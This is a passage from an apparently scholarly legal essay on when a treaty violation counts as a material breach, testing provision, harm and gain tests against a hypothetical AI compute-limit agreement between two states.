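Anthony Aust uses the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 as an example in *Modern Treaty Law and Practice* (2013). The example is useful here because the convention combines a total ban on chemical weapons with a large system of declarations and inspections. The treaty also lets each party keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous listed chemicals for research, medicine and protection against attack.

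A party that turns inspectors away from a suspected weapons plant commits a material breach under both readings, because the ban depends on inspection. So does a party that secretly makes ten kilograms of nerve agent for a weapon. That amount is small compared with a national arsenal, but the intended use makes the violation plainly significant.

Suppose a party holds ten kilograms more than the permitted tonne because its laboratory misread the scales, and all of it is for testing gas masks. The ceiling is probably essential, since it stops a permitted stock from growing into an arsenal. On the literal reading, the breach is therefore material. Another party might then claim the right to suspend the ban for itself under paragraph 2(c), though no foreign ministry would seriously argue this unless it already wanted chemical weapons.

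Defenders of the literal reading would answer that certainty is worth an occasional odd result. If any excess over one tonne is material, everyone knows in advance where the line is. If only a significant excess counts, a state can go over by ten kilograms, then fifty, and argue each time that the excess is still too small. The same could happen with a training threshold. On the cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example, exceeding 10²⁷ FLOP by one per cent takes only about 28 more hours of training. If that did not count as a material breach, a government might try two per cent next.

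This argument is weaker than it seems. The literal reading gives certainty about the size of the violation but not about the treaty's purpose or which provisions are essential to it, and the whaling judges show how much uncertainty that leaves. As a deterrent, it relies on a threat that the injured state may not want to carry out. If B ended the agreement over 28 hours of computing, it would lose A's restraint, and A knows this. B can deter small overruns more credibly with small countermeasures. A strict rule might also discourage honesty. If A's engineers discover that they miscounted and went slightly over the limit, A will hesitate to report the mistake when doing so would let B leave.

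The concern about pretexts has weaknesses. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can withdraw on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, so it hardly needs to use a weighing error as an excuse to leave. Pretexts matter more where a treaty has no exit clause, as in the agreement between A and B. Even there, a dishonest government can call a trivial violation significant as easily as it can call it material. Requiring a violation to be significant restrains such a government mainly when a court, an arbitrator or an influential group of other states will examine its claim.

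The objection about disproportion is stronger, because it applies to honest governments too. Under the literal reading, an overrun of 28 hours and one of six months create the same right to terminate. Simma and Tams can avoid this result by requiring the response to be proportionate, and Kirgis and the Restatement can avoid it by requiring the violation to be significant, but Article 60 states neither requirement. Both make the facts of the violation relevant, the first when B chooses its response and the second when deciding whether the breach is material. Simma and Tams's approach has the practical advantage of still letting B respond to a small violation under Article 60.

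The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention wrote their own rules for responding to violations rather than leaving the matter to Article 60. Under Article XII, the parties' conference may restrict the rights of a violator that fails to correct the problem, and may recommend collective measures where prohibited activities could do "serious damage" to the treaty's object and purpose. The conference must bring cases "of particular gravity" to the United Nations. These rules make the response depend on how serious the violation is, though they do not define a material breach.

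### South Africa's mandate over Namibia

Courts have rarely had to choose between the two readings. The International Court of Justice's *Namibia (S.W. Africa) (Advisory Opinion)* (1971) concerned a territory that South Africa had governed since the First World War under a League of Nations mandate. South Africa refused for years to report to the United Nations or accept its supervision. In 1966 the General Assembly declared the mandate terminated, and the Security Council later asked the Court about the legal consequences of South Africa's continued presence in the territory.

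The Court quoted Article 60's definition of material breach in paragraph 94. In the next paragraph, it found that the Assembly had identified both forms of material breach, repudiation and the violation of an essential provision. It described the Assembly as using a right to end a relationship after a "deliberate and persistent violation" that had destroyed the relationship's purpose. This description goes well beyond the definition, which does not require the violation to be deliberate or persistent, or to destroy the relationship's purpose.

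South Africa had objected that nobody could find a breach of its duty towards the inhabitants without a detailed factual investigation. The Court replied in paragraph 104 that South Africa had undeniably failed to submit to supervision and to render reports, which was "an essential part of the Mandate". The Court needed only the provision and the fact of the violation for this finding, so it did not have to measure the harm to the inhabitants. The opinion can therefore be cited for the view that reporting duties can be essential.

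Overall, the judges considered both the provision and the effects, but the opinion is weak authority for requiring a significant violation. South Africa's refusal had lasted some twenty years and would have been material on any reading. The Court mentioned a "serious breach" in paragraph 101, but it was discussing when the League could have revoked a mandate, not interpreting the words of Article 60.

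Gerald Fitzmaurice, by then a judge, dissented. According to Chatinakrob, he insisted that a state does not repudiate an obligation merely by denying that it exists. South Africa claimed that its duty to report had ended with the League. If Fitzmaurice was right, A would not repudiate the AI agreement by arguing in good faith that the threshold does not cover a certain kind of training. But if A acted on that argument and was wrong, it could still violate an essential provision.

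### The Danube and the symbol

The Danube judgment of 1997 is often cited on material breach but contributes little on this point. Hungary's main complaint, the diversion of the river, failed because the diversion came after Hungary had given notice of termination. Hungary also accused Czechoslovakia of violating three articles on water quality, nature and fishing by refusing to negotiate about new environmental findings. The International Court of Justice held in paragraph 107 that the evidence did not show a consistent refusal to consult, and that Hungary had helped create the deadlock. The Court therefore did not have to decide whether the three articles were essential.

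The judges came closest to applying the definition in paragraph 110, on Hungary's own earlier violation. They referred there to the violation of an essential provision and mentioned no requirement of gravity, but the outcome did not depend on this point. They did not weigh the effects of the diversion when they dealt with material breach.

In the *Interim Accord* case of 2011, the same court considered a small violation. Greece and the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia, now North Macedonia, had made an agreement in 1995 while still disputing the latter's name. Greece promised not to object if its neighbour applied to join international organisations under the provisional name. In Article 7, the neighbour promised to stop using the ancient sun symbol that had appeared on its flag. In 2008 Greece opposed its neighbour's admission to NATO. When the neighbour sued, Greece argued, among other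 things, that it had been responding to material breaches.

The judges found only one breach by the neighbour. One of its army regiments had displayed the symbol until 2004. They held in paragraph 163 that this did not amount to a material breach. They added that Greece had not shown that its action in 2008 was a response to the display, which had ended about four years earlier.

The ruling does not clearly show whether the Court relied on the importance of the provision or the effects of the breach. The Court described an "incident" and stressed that it was over, which seems to favour Kirgis, but it did not say why the incident fell short of a material breach. It may have thought the display too slight, or it may have thought the ban on the symbol was not essential to an agreement about normalising relations. Greece could fairly have argued that the ban was essential, since the dispute over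 the symbol was one of those the agreement was meant to calm.

Greece had also relied on the *exceptio non adimpleti contractus*, the principle that a party need not perform its obligations while the other side fails to perform its own. In paragraph 161, the Court did not decide whether that defence still exists in international law, because Greece had not met its conditions. In *Separate opinion of Judge Simma*, Simma (2011) thought the Court had missed an opportunity. He would have answered with "an unqualified 'no'", arguing that Article 60 already governs the matter. The judge ad hoc Greece had chosen took the opposite view.

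Their disagreement affects how much the word "material" matters. If the *exceptio* still applies, B could respond to A's missing evaluation report by withholding its own, however minor the lapse. If Simma is right, B must either show a material breach or meet the conditions for a countermeasure, which gives it more reason to describe a small violation as material.

### Secret calls to an arbitrator

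The clearest example of relying on a breach's effects is an arbitration between Croatia and Slovenia. The two countries agreed in 2009 to let a tribunal settle their land and sea border. In July 2015, newspapers published recordings of telephone calls between the arbitrator Slovenia had appointed and a Slovenian official working on the case. The arbitrator had disclosed the tribunal's confidential deliberations, and the two had discussed how to influence the other members. Both resigned. Croatia announced that it was ending the agreement because Slovenia had materially breached it.

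The tribunal filled its vacancies and examined Croatia's claim. It first concluded that it had jurisdiction to decide whether Croatia had validly acted under Article 60, a conclusion that Chatinakrob quotes and paragraph 198 of the final award repeats. In a partial award of June 2016, it held that Slovenia had violated the arbitration agreement but that Croatia could not terminate it. The new members could continue the case impartially, so the violations had not defeated the agreement's object and purpose, which was to settle the border peacefully and permanently.

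The tribunal's conclusion is hard to defend on the literal reading. An arbitration can't work without impartial arbitrators, so the rules that protect their independence are about as essential as a provision can be. The tribunal instead asked whether the violation had made the treaty's purpose unattainable. That test is also much stricter than the Restatement's, which requires only a significant violation, and secret coaching of an arbitrator is clearly significant. Coolidge had applied a similar standard to the plebiscite in 1925.

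The award deserves some caution as a precedent, because the tribunal was ruling on its own survival and had been able to repair the harm by replacing the people involved. Such a repair won't always be possible. If A trains a forbidden model, for example, replacing its engineers won't restore the earlier position. Croatia rejected the ruling, took no further part in the proceedings and refused to accept the border that the tribunal drew in 2017.

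## Judging a breach by the harm it causes

In the arbitration between Croatia and Slovenia, the tribunal ruled that the agreement remained in force because its purpose could still be achieved despite a serious violation. Judges in commercial cases have reasoned in much the same way for two centuries and have dealt with many more breaches. Their cases also show the method's main weakness: the parties often can't tell in advance how much harm would justify ending the agreement.

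### The missing nail

English law traditionally sorted the terms of a contract into conditions and warranties. Any breach of a condition, however slight, lets the other party end the contract, while a breach of a warranty gives it only a claim for money. A judge deciding whether a party can end the contract therefore has to classify the term and find a breach, but need not consider how much harm the breach caused. The literal reading of paragraph 3(b) treats an essential provision of a treaty much like a condition.

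The best-known challenge to the scheme is the Court of Appeal's decision in *Hong Kong Fir Shipping Co Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd* (1961). A Hong Kong company had hired out a 25-year-old cargo ship to a Japanese company, the charterer. The engines were in reasonable condition but needed a skilled crew, and the owner supplied too few engineers, under a chief engineer who drank. The ship reached Osaka in late May 1957, more than a month late, and needed repairs until mid-September. The charterer cancelled the contract on 6 June.

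The charterers argued that the owners' promise of a seaworthy ship was a condition. The promise was plainly important, since nobody can use a ship that is unfit to sail, but it also covered trivial defects. The contract required the ship to be fit "in every way", so a single nail missing from a timber would break it. Lord Ellenborough had made the same point about a nail in 1809. Lord Justice Upjohn thought it contrary to common sense to suppose that the parties had meant to let the charterers end the contract over something so trifling.

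Lord Justice Diplock concluded that many promises are neither conditions nor warranties, because some breaches of them are grave and others are not. Lawyers now call these innominate or intermediate terms. When one is broken, the judge must decide whether the breach has deprived the other party of "substantially the whole benefit" it was meant to get from the rest of the contract. The delay had not done that, so the charterers had cancelled wrongfully. Freight rates had fallen steeply in the meantime, and the charterers had to pay the owners £184,743.

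Nolan (2024), in *Hongkong Fir Shipping Co Ltd v Kawasaki Kisen Kaisha Ltd*, argues that the court's reasoning was less new than lawyers often suppose and that its most novel part was the third category of terms. Diplock himself presented his test as old, and thought it should be the same whether a breach or an accident had destroyed the benefit of the contract. The Vienna Convention treats the two situations separately, in Articles 60 and 62.

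Seaworthiness is a strong counterexample to the literal reading of paragraph 3(b), because it is plainly essential to the purpose of hiring a ship, but a trivial breach of it does not end the contract. Diplock explained that the promise is complex. It covers the hull, the machinery, the stores and the crew, and an owner can break it in hundreds of ways. The invented AI agreement's duty to run an agreed set of evaluations is similar, since A could leave out a whole test or merely use the wrong version of a question. A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is simpler and more like a delivery date, which Lord Justice Sellers said was clearly a condition.

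English law thus uses both tests. The parties can make any term a condition by saying so, though the judges repeated an old warning against inferring that intention too readily. Otherwise, whether a breach justifies ending the contract usually depends on its consequences. This can leave a party unsure whether it may terminate, as the charterers discovered, and a state ending a treaty would run the same risk.

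The harm test makes it harder to use a breach as a pretext. By June 1957 the charterers had a good reason to want to leave that was unrelated to the engine room. Fisher observes in *Uncertainty, Opportunism and the Intermediate Term* that parties are most tempted to end a contract for unrelated reasons when leaving has become more profitable than staying and claiming damages. Fisher nevertheless argues against the wide support for Diplock's approach. The protection against pretexts also depends on having a judge.

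### Detriment, expectation and foresight

The United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (1980), or CISG, applies a harm test to every obligation in a sale unless the parties agree otherwise. A buyer or seller can end the contract for a "fundamental breach". Article 25 defines this as a breach that causes the other party such detriment as "substantially to deprive him of what he is entitled to expect under the contract". The breach is not fundamental if the party in breach did not foresee that result and a reasonable person in its position would not have foreseen it.

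Ferrari (2006), in *Fundamental Breach of Contract Under the UN Sales Convention*, counts future and non-monetary losses as detriment. But requiring detriment still excludes some breaches of important duties. Liu (2005), in *Perspectives from the CISG, UNIDROIT Principles and PECL and case law*, gives the example of a seller who fails to insure the goods as promised, although they arrive safely. The duty was important, but the buyer has suffered no detriment unless the breach caused it some other loss, such as losing a customer.

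The detriment must also deprive the injured party of what it could expect. A 1978 draft referred only to "substantial detriment". Delegates at the 1980 conference complained that this was vague, so they tied the test to the contract. On Ferrari's reading, even a large loss meets the test only if the breach damages a justified expectation so badly that the injured party has lost its interest in the contract or cannot reasonably be expected to settle for money, a lower price or a repair.

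Some of the decisions collected by UNCITRAL (2016), the United Nations body for trade law, show how much harm courts have required before a party may end a contract. A buyer could not end the contract over frozen meat that was too fat and too moist and worth 25.5 per cent less than it should have been, because the buyer could still resell or process it. A bill of lading (the carrier's receipt for the cargo) dated 1999 instead of 1998 did not justify ending the contract either. Ending the contract was justified when a packaging machine reached only a third of the agreed output, even after many attempts to fix it.

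The contract also limits what a party may expect. In one German case, a seller delivered mussels containing more cadmium than the recommended limit in the buyer's country. The court found no breach, because the seller had not agreed to meet that country's standards. Similarly, if A trained a dangerous model below 10²⁷ FLOP and evaluated and reported it as the agreement required, B might be in real danger without having lost anything the agreement promised.

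Two of the rules UNCITRAL describes fill gaps in Article 60. Being late is not normally a fundamental breach, but the injured party can set a new deadline for delivery or payment and end the contract if the other side misses that too. Several breaches together make a fundamental breach more likely, but not certain. Twenty late declarations of chip clusters, which are hard to add together under paragraph 3(b), would be easier to deal with under the sales convention.

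The defence of foreseeability would cause problems in an AI treaty. Ferrari agrees with the majority view that what matters is what the party in breach could foresee when it made the contract. A might say that when it signed, nobody could have predicted what a model of that size could do. That defence would be weak if the model escaped human control, because the preamble names that danger, but stronger if the model helped someone make a weapon that neither government had considered.

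Koch (1999), in *The Concept of Fundamental Breach of Contract*, complains that the wording of Article 25 hardly lets the parties tell whether a breach is fundamental before one of them ends the contract. He reports from his practice in Germany that businesses often exclude the sales convention, partly because of such vague provisions, though he admits he has no data on this.

Two later model codes, which Liu discusses alongside Article 25, consider more than harm. Under the *Principles of European Contract Law* (1998), a breach is fundamental if it meets any one of three conditions: strict compliance was "of the essence", the breach causes a foreseeable and substantial deprivation, or the breach is intentional and gives the other party reason to believe that it cannot rely on future performance. The UNIDROIT *Principles of International Commercial Contracts* (1994) list similar points as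 factors to weigh. A single definition can therefore include the provision test, the harm test and something close to Fitzmaurice's lost confidence.

### Five circumstances in American law

American contract law uses the word "material", but not in the sense of Article 60. Section 241 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which Open Casebook's *Breach* reproduces with its official comments, lists five circumstances for a court to consider:

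- how much of the benefit it reasonably expected the injured party will lose
- how well compensation can make up for that loss
- how much the party in breach will forfeit if it loses its rights under the contract
- how likely that party is to put the failure right
- how far it has acted in good faith.

These are circumstances to weigh, not conditions that must all be met. The New Jersey Courts repeat them in a model instruction for juries.

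Two examples in the Restatement show that neither the contract's wording nor the violator's motive decides whether a breach is material. In the first, a builder promises to use pipe made by a firm called Reading, but a subcontractor mistakenly installs identical pipe from another maker. In the second, a builder finishes a $250,000 supermarket but, angry about an unrelated dispute, refuses to build a cover over a compressor, which another builder would do for $300. Neither breach is material, even though the second is deliberate, so each owner must pay the balance of the price, less any damages.

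Of the circumstances in section 241, the one about compensation could be the most useful for commitments on AI. According to the official comment, difficulty in proving the amount of a loss makes compensation less adequate, which counts in favour of finding the breach material. Unmeasurable harm can therefore help the injured party's case rather than defeat it, provided the party can show it lost something of value.

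Under the Restatement, a material failure lets the injured party suspend its own performance, but does not end the contract at once. If an owner misses a $5,000 payment on a house under construction, the builder may stop work, but must resume if the owner pays in time. The builder is free of the contract only once it is too late to cure the failure. Article 60, by contrast, does not require the injured state to suspend the treaty before terminating it.

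### Counting lost trade

States have accepted a harm test in trade treaties. A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) may complain when another member's conduct has caused "nullification or impairment", meaning the loss or reduction of a benefit the complaining member was due under the trade agreements. The complaining member usually does not have to prove this harm, because under Article 3.8 of the WTO's dispute rules an infringement normally creates a presumption of harm, which the accused member must rebut. The provision has caused some confusion, and Davies (2010) argues in *The Dsu Article 3.8 Presumption* that the prevailing interpretation does not fit its plain language.

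If the violator does not comply, the injured member may, with authorisation, suspend trade concessions, for example by raising tariffs, but only to a level equivalent to the harm (the "nullification or impairment") it has suffered.

Suppose that A and B are both members and that A unlawfully restricts imports of beef from B. B's sales to A fall from $300 million a year to $60 million, and B claims $240 million. A shows that disease in B's herds would have cut sales to $250 million anyway. The restriction therefore caused a loss of $190 million a year, and B may withdraw concessions up to that level. These figures are invented, but arbitrators in a real case would also need a record of actual trade and a plausible estimate of what trade would have been without the violation.

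In *The Myth of ‘Rebalancing’ Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, Spamann considers it misguided to describe such retaliation as restoring the balance between the two members, as many people do. His criticism is a reason not to assume that "equivalent" has an obvious meaning, even where both sides count in dollars.

WTO adjudicators presume harm when deciding whether a member has a case, and measure it when deciding how strong a response to allow. They don't measure it to decide whether a member may leave the treaty. WTO law is therefore closer to the rule that countermeasures must be commensurate with the injury than to the definition of material breach, and it only partly supports a harm test in Article 60.

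### Why security treaties are different

Commercial courts can set a high threshold for ending a contract because the injured party can still claim money for a lesser breach. The charterers in *Hongkong Fir* could seek damages for the delay even though they had no right to cancel. An injured state also has a legal right to reparation, but often no court can award it, and money would be a poor substitute for lost security. The *Hongkong Fir* threshold would therefore be too high for a security treaty if lawyers copied it unchanged.

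A bigger problem is that the risk from a forbidden model can last. While Liu's uninsured goods were at sea, the buyer bore a risk that the seller had promised to cover. That risk ended when the goods arrived, so the law could sensibly disregard it. If A trains a forbidden model and nothing goes wrong for a year, A still has the model and may copy it, alter it or put it to a new use. Under a test of actual harm, B could not invoke a material breach during that year, and A could train more forbidden models without facing termination until an accident happened.

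Contract law also normally compares a party's loss with what that party was promised. An uncontrollable system would endanger everyone, including A's own population and states that had never signed the agreement. If the treaty had five parties, perhaps none could show that it was worse off than the rest. All would have suffered serious harm, but an equivalent response would make little sense. B could not calculate its share of a danger to the whole world in the way that an exporter can count its own lost sales.

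Even when the harm is visible, B might not be able to connect it to the breach. Suppose that three years after A's forbidden run, software of unknown origin shuts down hospitals in B. The forbidden model may have written it, but so may a later, lawful model, a stolen and altered copy, or a system in a third country. B would have to choose between many possible causes, with most of the evidence held by others, while the judges in the shipping case had to explain the delays of one ship with one crew. UNCITRAL notes that under Article 25 the injured party has to prove that the breach deprived it of what it could expect.

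By then, ending the agreement would do little to protect B. A charterer that ends a contract because of delay can stop paying and hire another ship. But B would only be free to train larger models, and that would not remove A's model or repair the hospitals. A test that depends on actual harm therefore works worst for the violations that are most important for a security treaty to prevent.

### Counting harm before it happens

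The obvious reply is to count expected harm, which courts already do to some extent. Diplock considered both the delay that had already happened and the delay that was likely to follow, as of the time the charterers cancelled. A court using the same method for AI would ask what harm B could reasonably expect from A's forbidden run, without waiting for an accident.

In its simplest form, expected harm is the increase in the probability of a loss multiplied by the size of that loss. Suppose B fears a disaster costing $1 trillion. If A's run raises its probability by one in a hundred, the expected harm is $10 billion. If the increase is only one in a hundred thousand, the expected harm is $10 million. The two governments' experts could easily disagree by this much, because neither side has a record of such disasters from which to estimate the odds. An arbitrator could use the formula to identify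 what they disagree about, but not to decide who is right.

Contract law gives only limited help here. Article 72 of the sales convention (CISG-online, *Art. 72 CISG*) lets a party end a contract before performance is due if it is clear that the other will commit a fundamental breach. If time allows, it must first give notice so that the other side can offer adequate assurance that it will perform. UNCITRAL reports that courts require a very high probability of such a breach, though not complete certainty. This rule could help B when A has assembled a cluster for a forbidden run but has not started it, whereas the Danube judgment would make B wait. But because the rule is about whether a breach is likely, it does not show how to treat one that has certainly happened and has a small chance of causing an enormous loss.

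A better way to use the contract cases is to ask what B was entitled to expect from the agreement. Besides the absence of disasters, B expected to know that A was not training above the threshold, so that it could safely hold back itself. A hidden cluster therefore harms B immediately, even if A never uses it, which fits Fitzmaurice's idea of lost confidence. Ferrari similarly allows that breaking a secondary duty in a sale can be fundamental if it damages the trust the parties need to carry out the contract. On this view the harm already exists, so B doesn't need to forecast a catastrophe to prove it.

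B could then describe every violation as a loss of assurance, and the harm test would add nothing to the provision test. Requiring the loss to be substantial should prevent this in most cases. A cluster declared a week late leaves B uninformed for a week, while one hidden for two years gives B reason to doubt everything A reported in that time. The parties will dispute cases in between, but those disputes will concern facts such as how many chips A concealed and for how long. An arbitrator can judge those facts more reliably than the odds of a disaster.

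A presumption could solve part of the problem of proof. Once B had shown that A exceeded the threshold, the arbitrator would presume serious harm under the agreement unless A proved otherwise, as the trade rules do for an infringement. This would be fair in one respect, because A has the computer logs, the model and the engineers. If the overrun came from a counting error and lasted only a few hours, A could show that from its records.

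A would find it much harder to prove that a large forbidden model was harmless. It might have to give inspectors access to the model, and so reveal technology that it wants to keep from B. Tests could show that the model did nothing dangerous in the conditions the inspectors tried, but could not rule out danger in later use. If no evidence were enough to rebut the presumption of harm, any proven violation would count as material, and the parties would in effect have adopted the provision test. If a few favourable test results were enough, A could choose which ones to submit. The parties would therefore need to agree on a list of evidence that could rebut the presumption before either knew which of them would have to produce it.

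## Judging a breach by what the violator gains

What a state saved by breaking an agreement is often easier to establish than the harm it did. If A skips the agreed evaluations on a new model, accountants can estimate what the tests would have cost, even when nobody knows whether the model is dangerous. The gain test counts these savings and anything else A obtained through the violation.

A violator's gain can differ greatly from the harm it causes. State A might save $50 million by skipping the evaluations on a model that turns out to be safe, and hurt no one. Or it might save only $20,000 by skipping the one test that would have shown the model could break into hospital networks. Gain and harm are more closely linked when states compete for power, because State B loses security as A grows stronger. Governments partly have this in mind when they ask whether an arms-control violation is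 "militarily significant".

### Delayed and avoided spending

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has measured violators' savings for decades, and in 1984 it designed a computer model for this called BEN, short for "benefit". Under the policy that EPA (2005) describes, a civil penalty usually has one part that reflects the gravity of the violation and another that takes back at least what the violator gained, so that the violator has no advantage over competitors who paid to comply.

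A factory that installs a filter three years late can invest the money elsewhere in the meantime, and it never pays the running costs for those three years. Training notes from NEWMOA (2022), an association of waste officials in the north-eastern United States, describe the calculation of this gain as a comparison of what happened with what should have happened. According to EPA's *Penalty and Financial Models*, a user of BEN needs the dates of violation and compliance, the cost of complying and the date of the penalty payment. BEN converts the spending to present value, which is what a later sum is worth at an earlier date, given the return the money could have earned.

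Suppose A should have opened a $100 million laboratory for the agreed evaluations and spent $20 million on it at the end of each year. Instead, A opens it three years late and pays a penalty the same day. A can earn 10 per cent a year on its money. Unlike BEN, this example ignores taxes and inflation.

- **Delayed spending:** $100 million paid three years late has a present value of 100 ÷ 1.1³, or $75.1 million, so the delay saved A $24.9 million.
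- **Avoided spending:** A never made the three annual payments, which had a present value of $49.7 million.
- **Total:** A had gained $74.6 million as of the day the laboratory should have opened. With three years' interest, this comes to $99.3 million on the day it pays.

The result depends heavily on the rate of return. Fuhrman (2001), a consultant writing for an advocacy group, reports that until late 1992 BEN used the return that shareholders expect (the cost of equity capital), then about 15 to 18 per cent. At 15 per cent, A's gain would be about $122 million. Governments have no shareholders, so A and B would have to agree on a rate in advance.

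The method suits duties that cost money to perform, such as evaluations and reports. It is of little use for the training threshold, because A saves nothing by exceeding it. Instead, A pays more for the larger run and gains a more capable model. EPA calls this kind of gain an "illegal competitive advantage" and gives the example of selling the banned pesticide DDT on the black market. BEN does not cover such gains. EPA concluded that a general computer model for calculating them was infeasible, and assesses them case by case. The gain from the most serious violation of the AI agreement could therefore be about as hard to measure as the harm. The price of the forbidden run would give only a lower bound on what A expected the model to be worth.

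EPA also uses the violator's gain to set the size of a penalty. It assesses the seriousness of the violation separately, under "gravity", so its practice gives only limited support to a gain test for material breach.

### The deterrence condition

Taking back the gain deters a violator only if it expects to be caught every time. Otherwise the penalty must be larger, to make up for the violations that nobody discovers. For a state that weighs average gains against average losses, the condition is:

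probability of detection × loss imposed > gain

If A would gain $200 million from a violation and has a one-in-four chance of being caught, the loss it faces if caught must exceed $800 million to deter it. With a loss of $600 million, A would lose $150 million on average and still come out $50 million ahead. The $800 million includes anything A has to give up if caught. If inspectors could take back the full $200 million gain, the additional penalty would need to exceed $600 million. But full recovery is unlikely because a large training run is so hard to undo.

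Better verification can replace some of the punishment. If B raised the chance of detection to one in two, a loss of just over $400 million would be enough. But the probability that matters is that B both detects the violation and acts on it. If B acts on only half the violations it detects, the required loss doubles.

### Why termination makes a poor fine

When B terminates the agreement, A loses the value of B's continued compliance. That value depends on the agreement, not on what A gained from the violation. If B's compliance is worth $500 million to A, even the certainty of termination would not deter the violation in the example, because the loss must exceed $800 million. If A already wants to leave the agreement, termination does not punish it.

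Suppose instead that B's compliance is worth $5 billion to A, and A's compliance is worth $4 billion to B. If B terminated the agreement, A would lose far more than the $200 million it gained from the violation, but B would have to give up $4 billion, so A may doubt that B would do it. If A thinks there is one chance in ten that B would terminate after detecting the violation, its expected loss is $5 billion × ¼ × ⅒, or $125 million. That is less than A's gain, so A violates the agreement.

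The law professors Posner and Sykes (2011) likewise argue in *Efficient Breach of International Law* that the best response may be more or less than abandoning the treaty. In one of their examples, two states agree to build a power plant on a shared river, and one breaks the agreement after the other has finished its part, so the other cannot retaliate by stopping work. B would be in a similar position if it had already shown A's inspectors where its clusters were, since it could not take that knowledge back. But in a treaty with thousands of obligations, ending the whole treaty over a breach of one would destroy much useful cooperation.

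Suspension works better as a penalty because B can limit it to certain provisions or a number of months. It can still hurt B, which affects how often governments punish violations. Posner and Sykes expect too little retaliation against violations of nuclear non-proliferation rules, because economic sanctions also hurt firms in the states that impose them. They expect too much retaliation in trade, because officials may welcome an excuse to protect domestic industries.

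### Efficient breach and its critics

Whether a penalty should exceed the violator's gain depends on whether the parties want to prevent every violation. According to Brewster (2013), in *Posner and Sykes Book Symposium*, remedies must remove the gain, adjusted for the chance of detection, if they are to deter all breaches, but need only compensate the injured party if the aim is to allow breaches that do more good than harm.

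Posner and Sykes borrow the idea of efficient breach from contract law, where a party may do better to pay damages than to perform a promise that has become very expensive. In their view, a state should be free to break a rule if it gains more than others lose and compensates them. The penalty should therefore equal the harm, or three times the harm if other states detect only one violation in three.

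Suppose a violation is worth $300 million to A, costs B $100 million and has a one-in-three chance of detection. Under Posner and Sykes's rule, A faces a penalty of $300 million if caught, or $100 million on average. A commits the violation, and the two states together are $200 million better off. Under a rule designed to deter every breach, the penalty would exceed $900 million and A would comply, which Posner and Sykes would consider a waste because the states would forgo that $200 million.

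Posner and Sykes's main example is Europe's long-running ban on hormone-treated beef, which WTO adjudicators found unlawful. Europe kept the ban and faced retaliation from the United States and Canada. Posner and Sykes think it quite possible that European officials benefited more from the ban than officials abroad lost. They also defend some breaches as a way of changing bad law. In 1945 President Truman claimed control of the continental shelf off the American coast, contrary to the rules of the time. Other countries made similar claims instead of protesting, and the law changed.

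Posner and Sykes consider the proportionality rule for countermeasures broadly consistent with their theory, but they question the 1978 *Air Services* award because it let the United States inflict the larger loss.

Joost Pauwelyn takes the opposite view in *Optimal Protection of International Law* (2008). As Posner and Sykes summarise him, a state should not normally be able to take away another state's legal entitlement without its consent, even if it pays. Brewster also sees advantages in requiring consent. Governments know their own political losses better than any arbitrator and can use that knowledge when they bargain. Damages may also fail to compensate injured states that never sue. Many cotton producers suffered from American subsidies, but only Brazil brought a case.

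Posner and Sykes answer that renegotiation is slow and expensive when many states are involved, because any of them can hold out for a better deal. They concede that renegotiation is most plausible for a treaty between two states on a narrow range of issues. The agreement between A and B fits that description fairly well, so even by their reasoning A should usually ask B for permission before exceeding the threshold.

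They also doubt that violations do much damage to the reputation of an open democracy, since other governments can judge its intentions from its laws and public debates. But the violator may also suffer in other ways. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that a state that withdraws from a treaty damages its relations with the remaining members, who then ratify fewer agreements with it. He studies withdrawal, which is often lawful, but a breach could plausibly cause at least as much resentment.

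The theory is most convincing for violations with small, measurable effects. Posner and Sykes imagine a town in Tonga that tightens its building code after a fire and ignores WTO procedures, and no foreign exporter notices. A late report on a harmless model would be similar. An oversized training run is different, because much of its danger falls on outsiders. Posner and Sykes acknowledge a comparable problem with preemptive war. A state that attacks first does not suffer all the harm it causes, so its judgment that the attack is worthwhile is unreliable.

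### Release as a response to breach

A violation can also free the other parties to a treaty from their promises. In *Responses to Breach of a Treaty and Rationalist IR Theory*, Setear calls this "release" and pairs it with remediation, the subject of the law of state responsibility. He opens with a hypothetical treaty in which a dozen nations promise not to build or operate breeder reactors, nuclear reactors that can produce more fuel than they use. Two years later, satellite pictures show that one nation has begun building a containment vessel of a kind used only with breeders. Setear asks what the other eleven may do, and whether one of them may start building a breeder.

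Under Article 60, the violation is very probably material because the ban on building breeders is the treaty's central provision, although the violator has gained little so far and harmed nobody. Releasing the other eleven parties from the ban may also be a weak penalty. If ten of them don't want to build a breeder, the freedom to build one is worth nothing to them and puts little pressure on the violator. If the eleventh does want one, release allows it to build one, leaving the region with two breeders instead of one.

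Setear's treaty has one advantage over the agreement between A and B. It prohibits building the reactor as well as operating it, so the other parties can act before the reactor runs, whereas B has to wait for the forbidden training run.

### Punishing on uncertain evidence

The deterrence condition assumes that B never punishes A by mistake. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) dropped a similar assumption from the theory of cartels, which are groups of firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Cartels usually have to police themselves, much as states do. In the model, each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce, so a low price may mean that another firm cheated or only that demand was weak.

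The firms keep to the agreement while the price stays above a threshold. If the price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then cooperate again. No firm in the model cheats, but price wars still break out when demand is weak. The firms have to carry out these price wars because any of them could cheat safely if the others blamed every low price on weak demand.

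Suppose B relies on an imprecise quarterly reading of A's training activity and suspends the agreement when the reading is above a limit. B can set a strict limit or a tolerant one. Each quarter of suspension costs A $100 million, and cheating for a quarter earns A $200 million. These figures are invented and don't account for interest.

| | Strict alarm | Tolerant alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm if A complies | 10% | 2% |
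| Chance of an alarm if A cheats | 50% | 30% |
| Shortest suspension that deters A | 6 quarters | 8 quarters |
| Average cost to A of false alarms, per quarter of compliance | $60 million | $16 million |

Under the strict alarm, cheating raises A's risk of suspension by 40 percentage points. A six-quarter suspension therefore adds $240 million to A's expected loss from cheating, which is enough to deter it. The tolerant alarm misses more cheating and needs a longer suspension, but it costs a complying state much less. If B instead terminated the agreement at the first alarm, an agreement that both states were keeping would last an average of two and a half years under the strict alarm.

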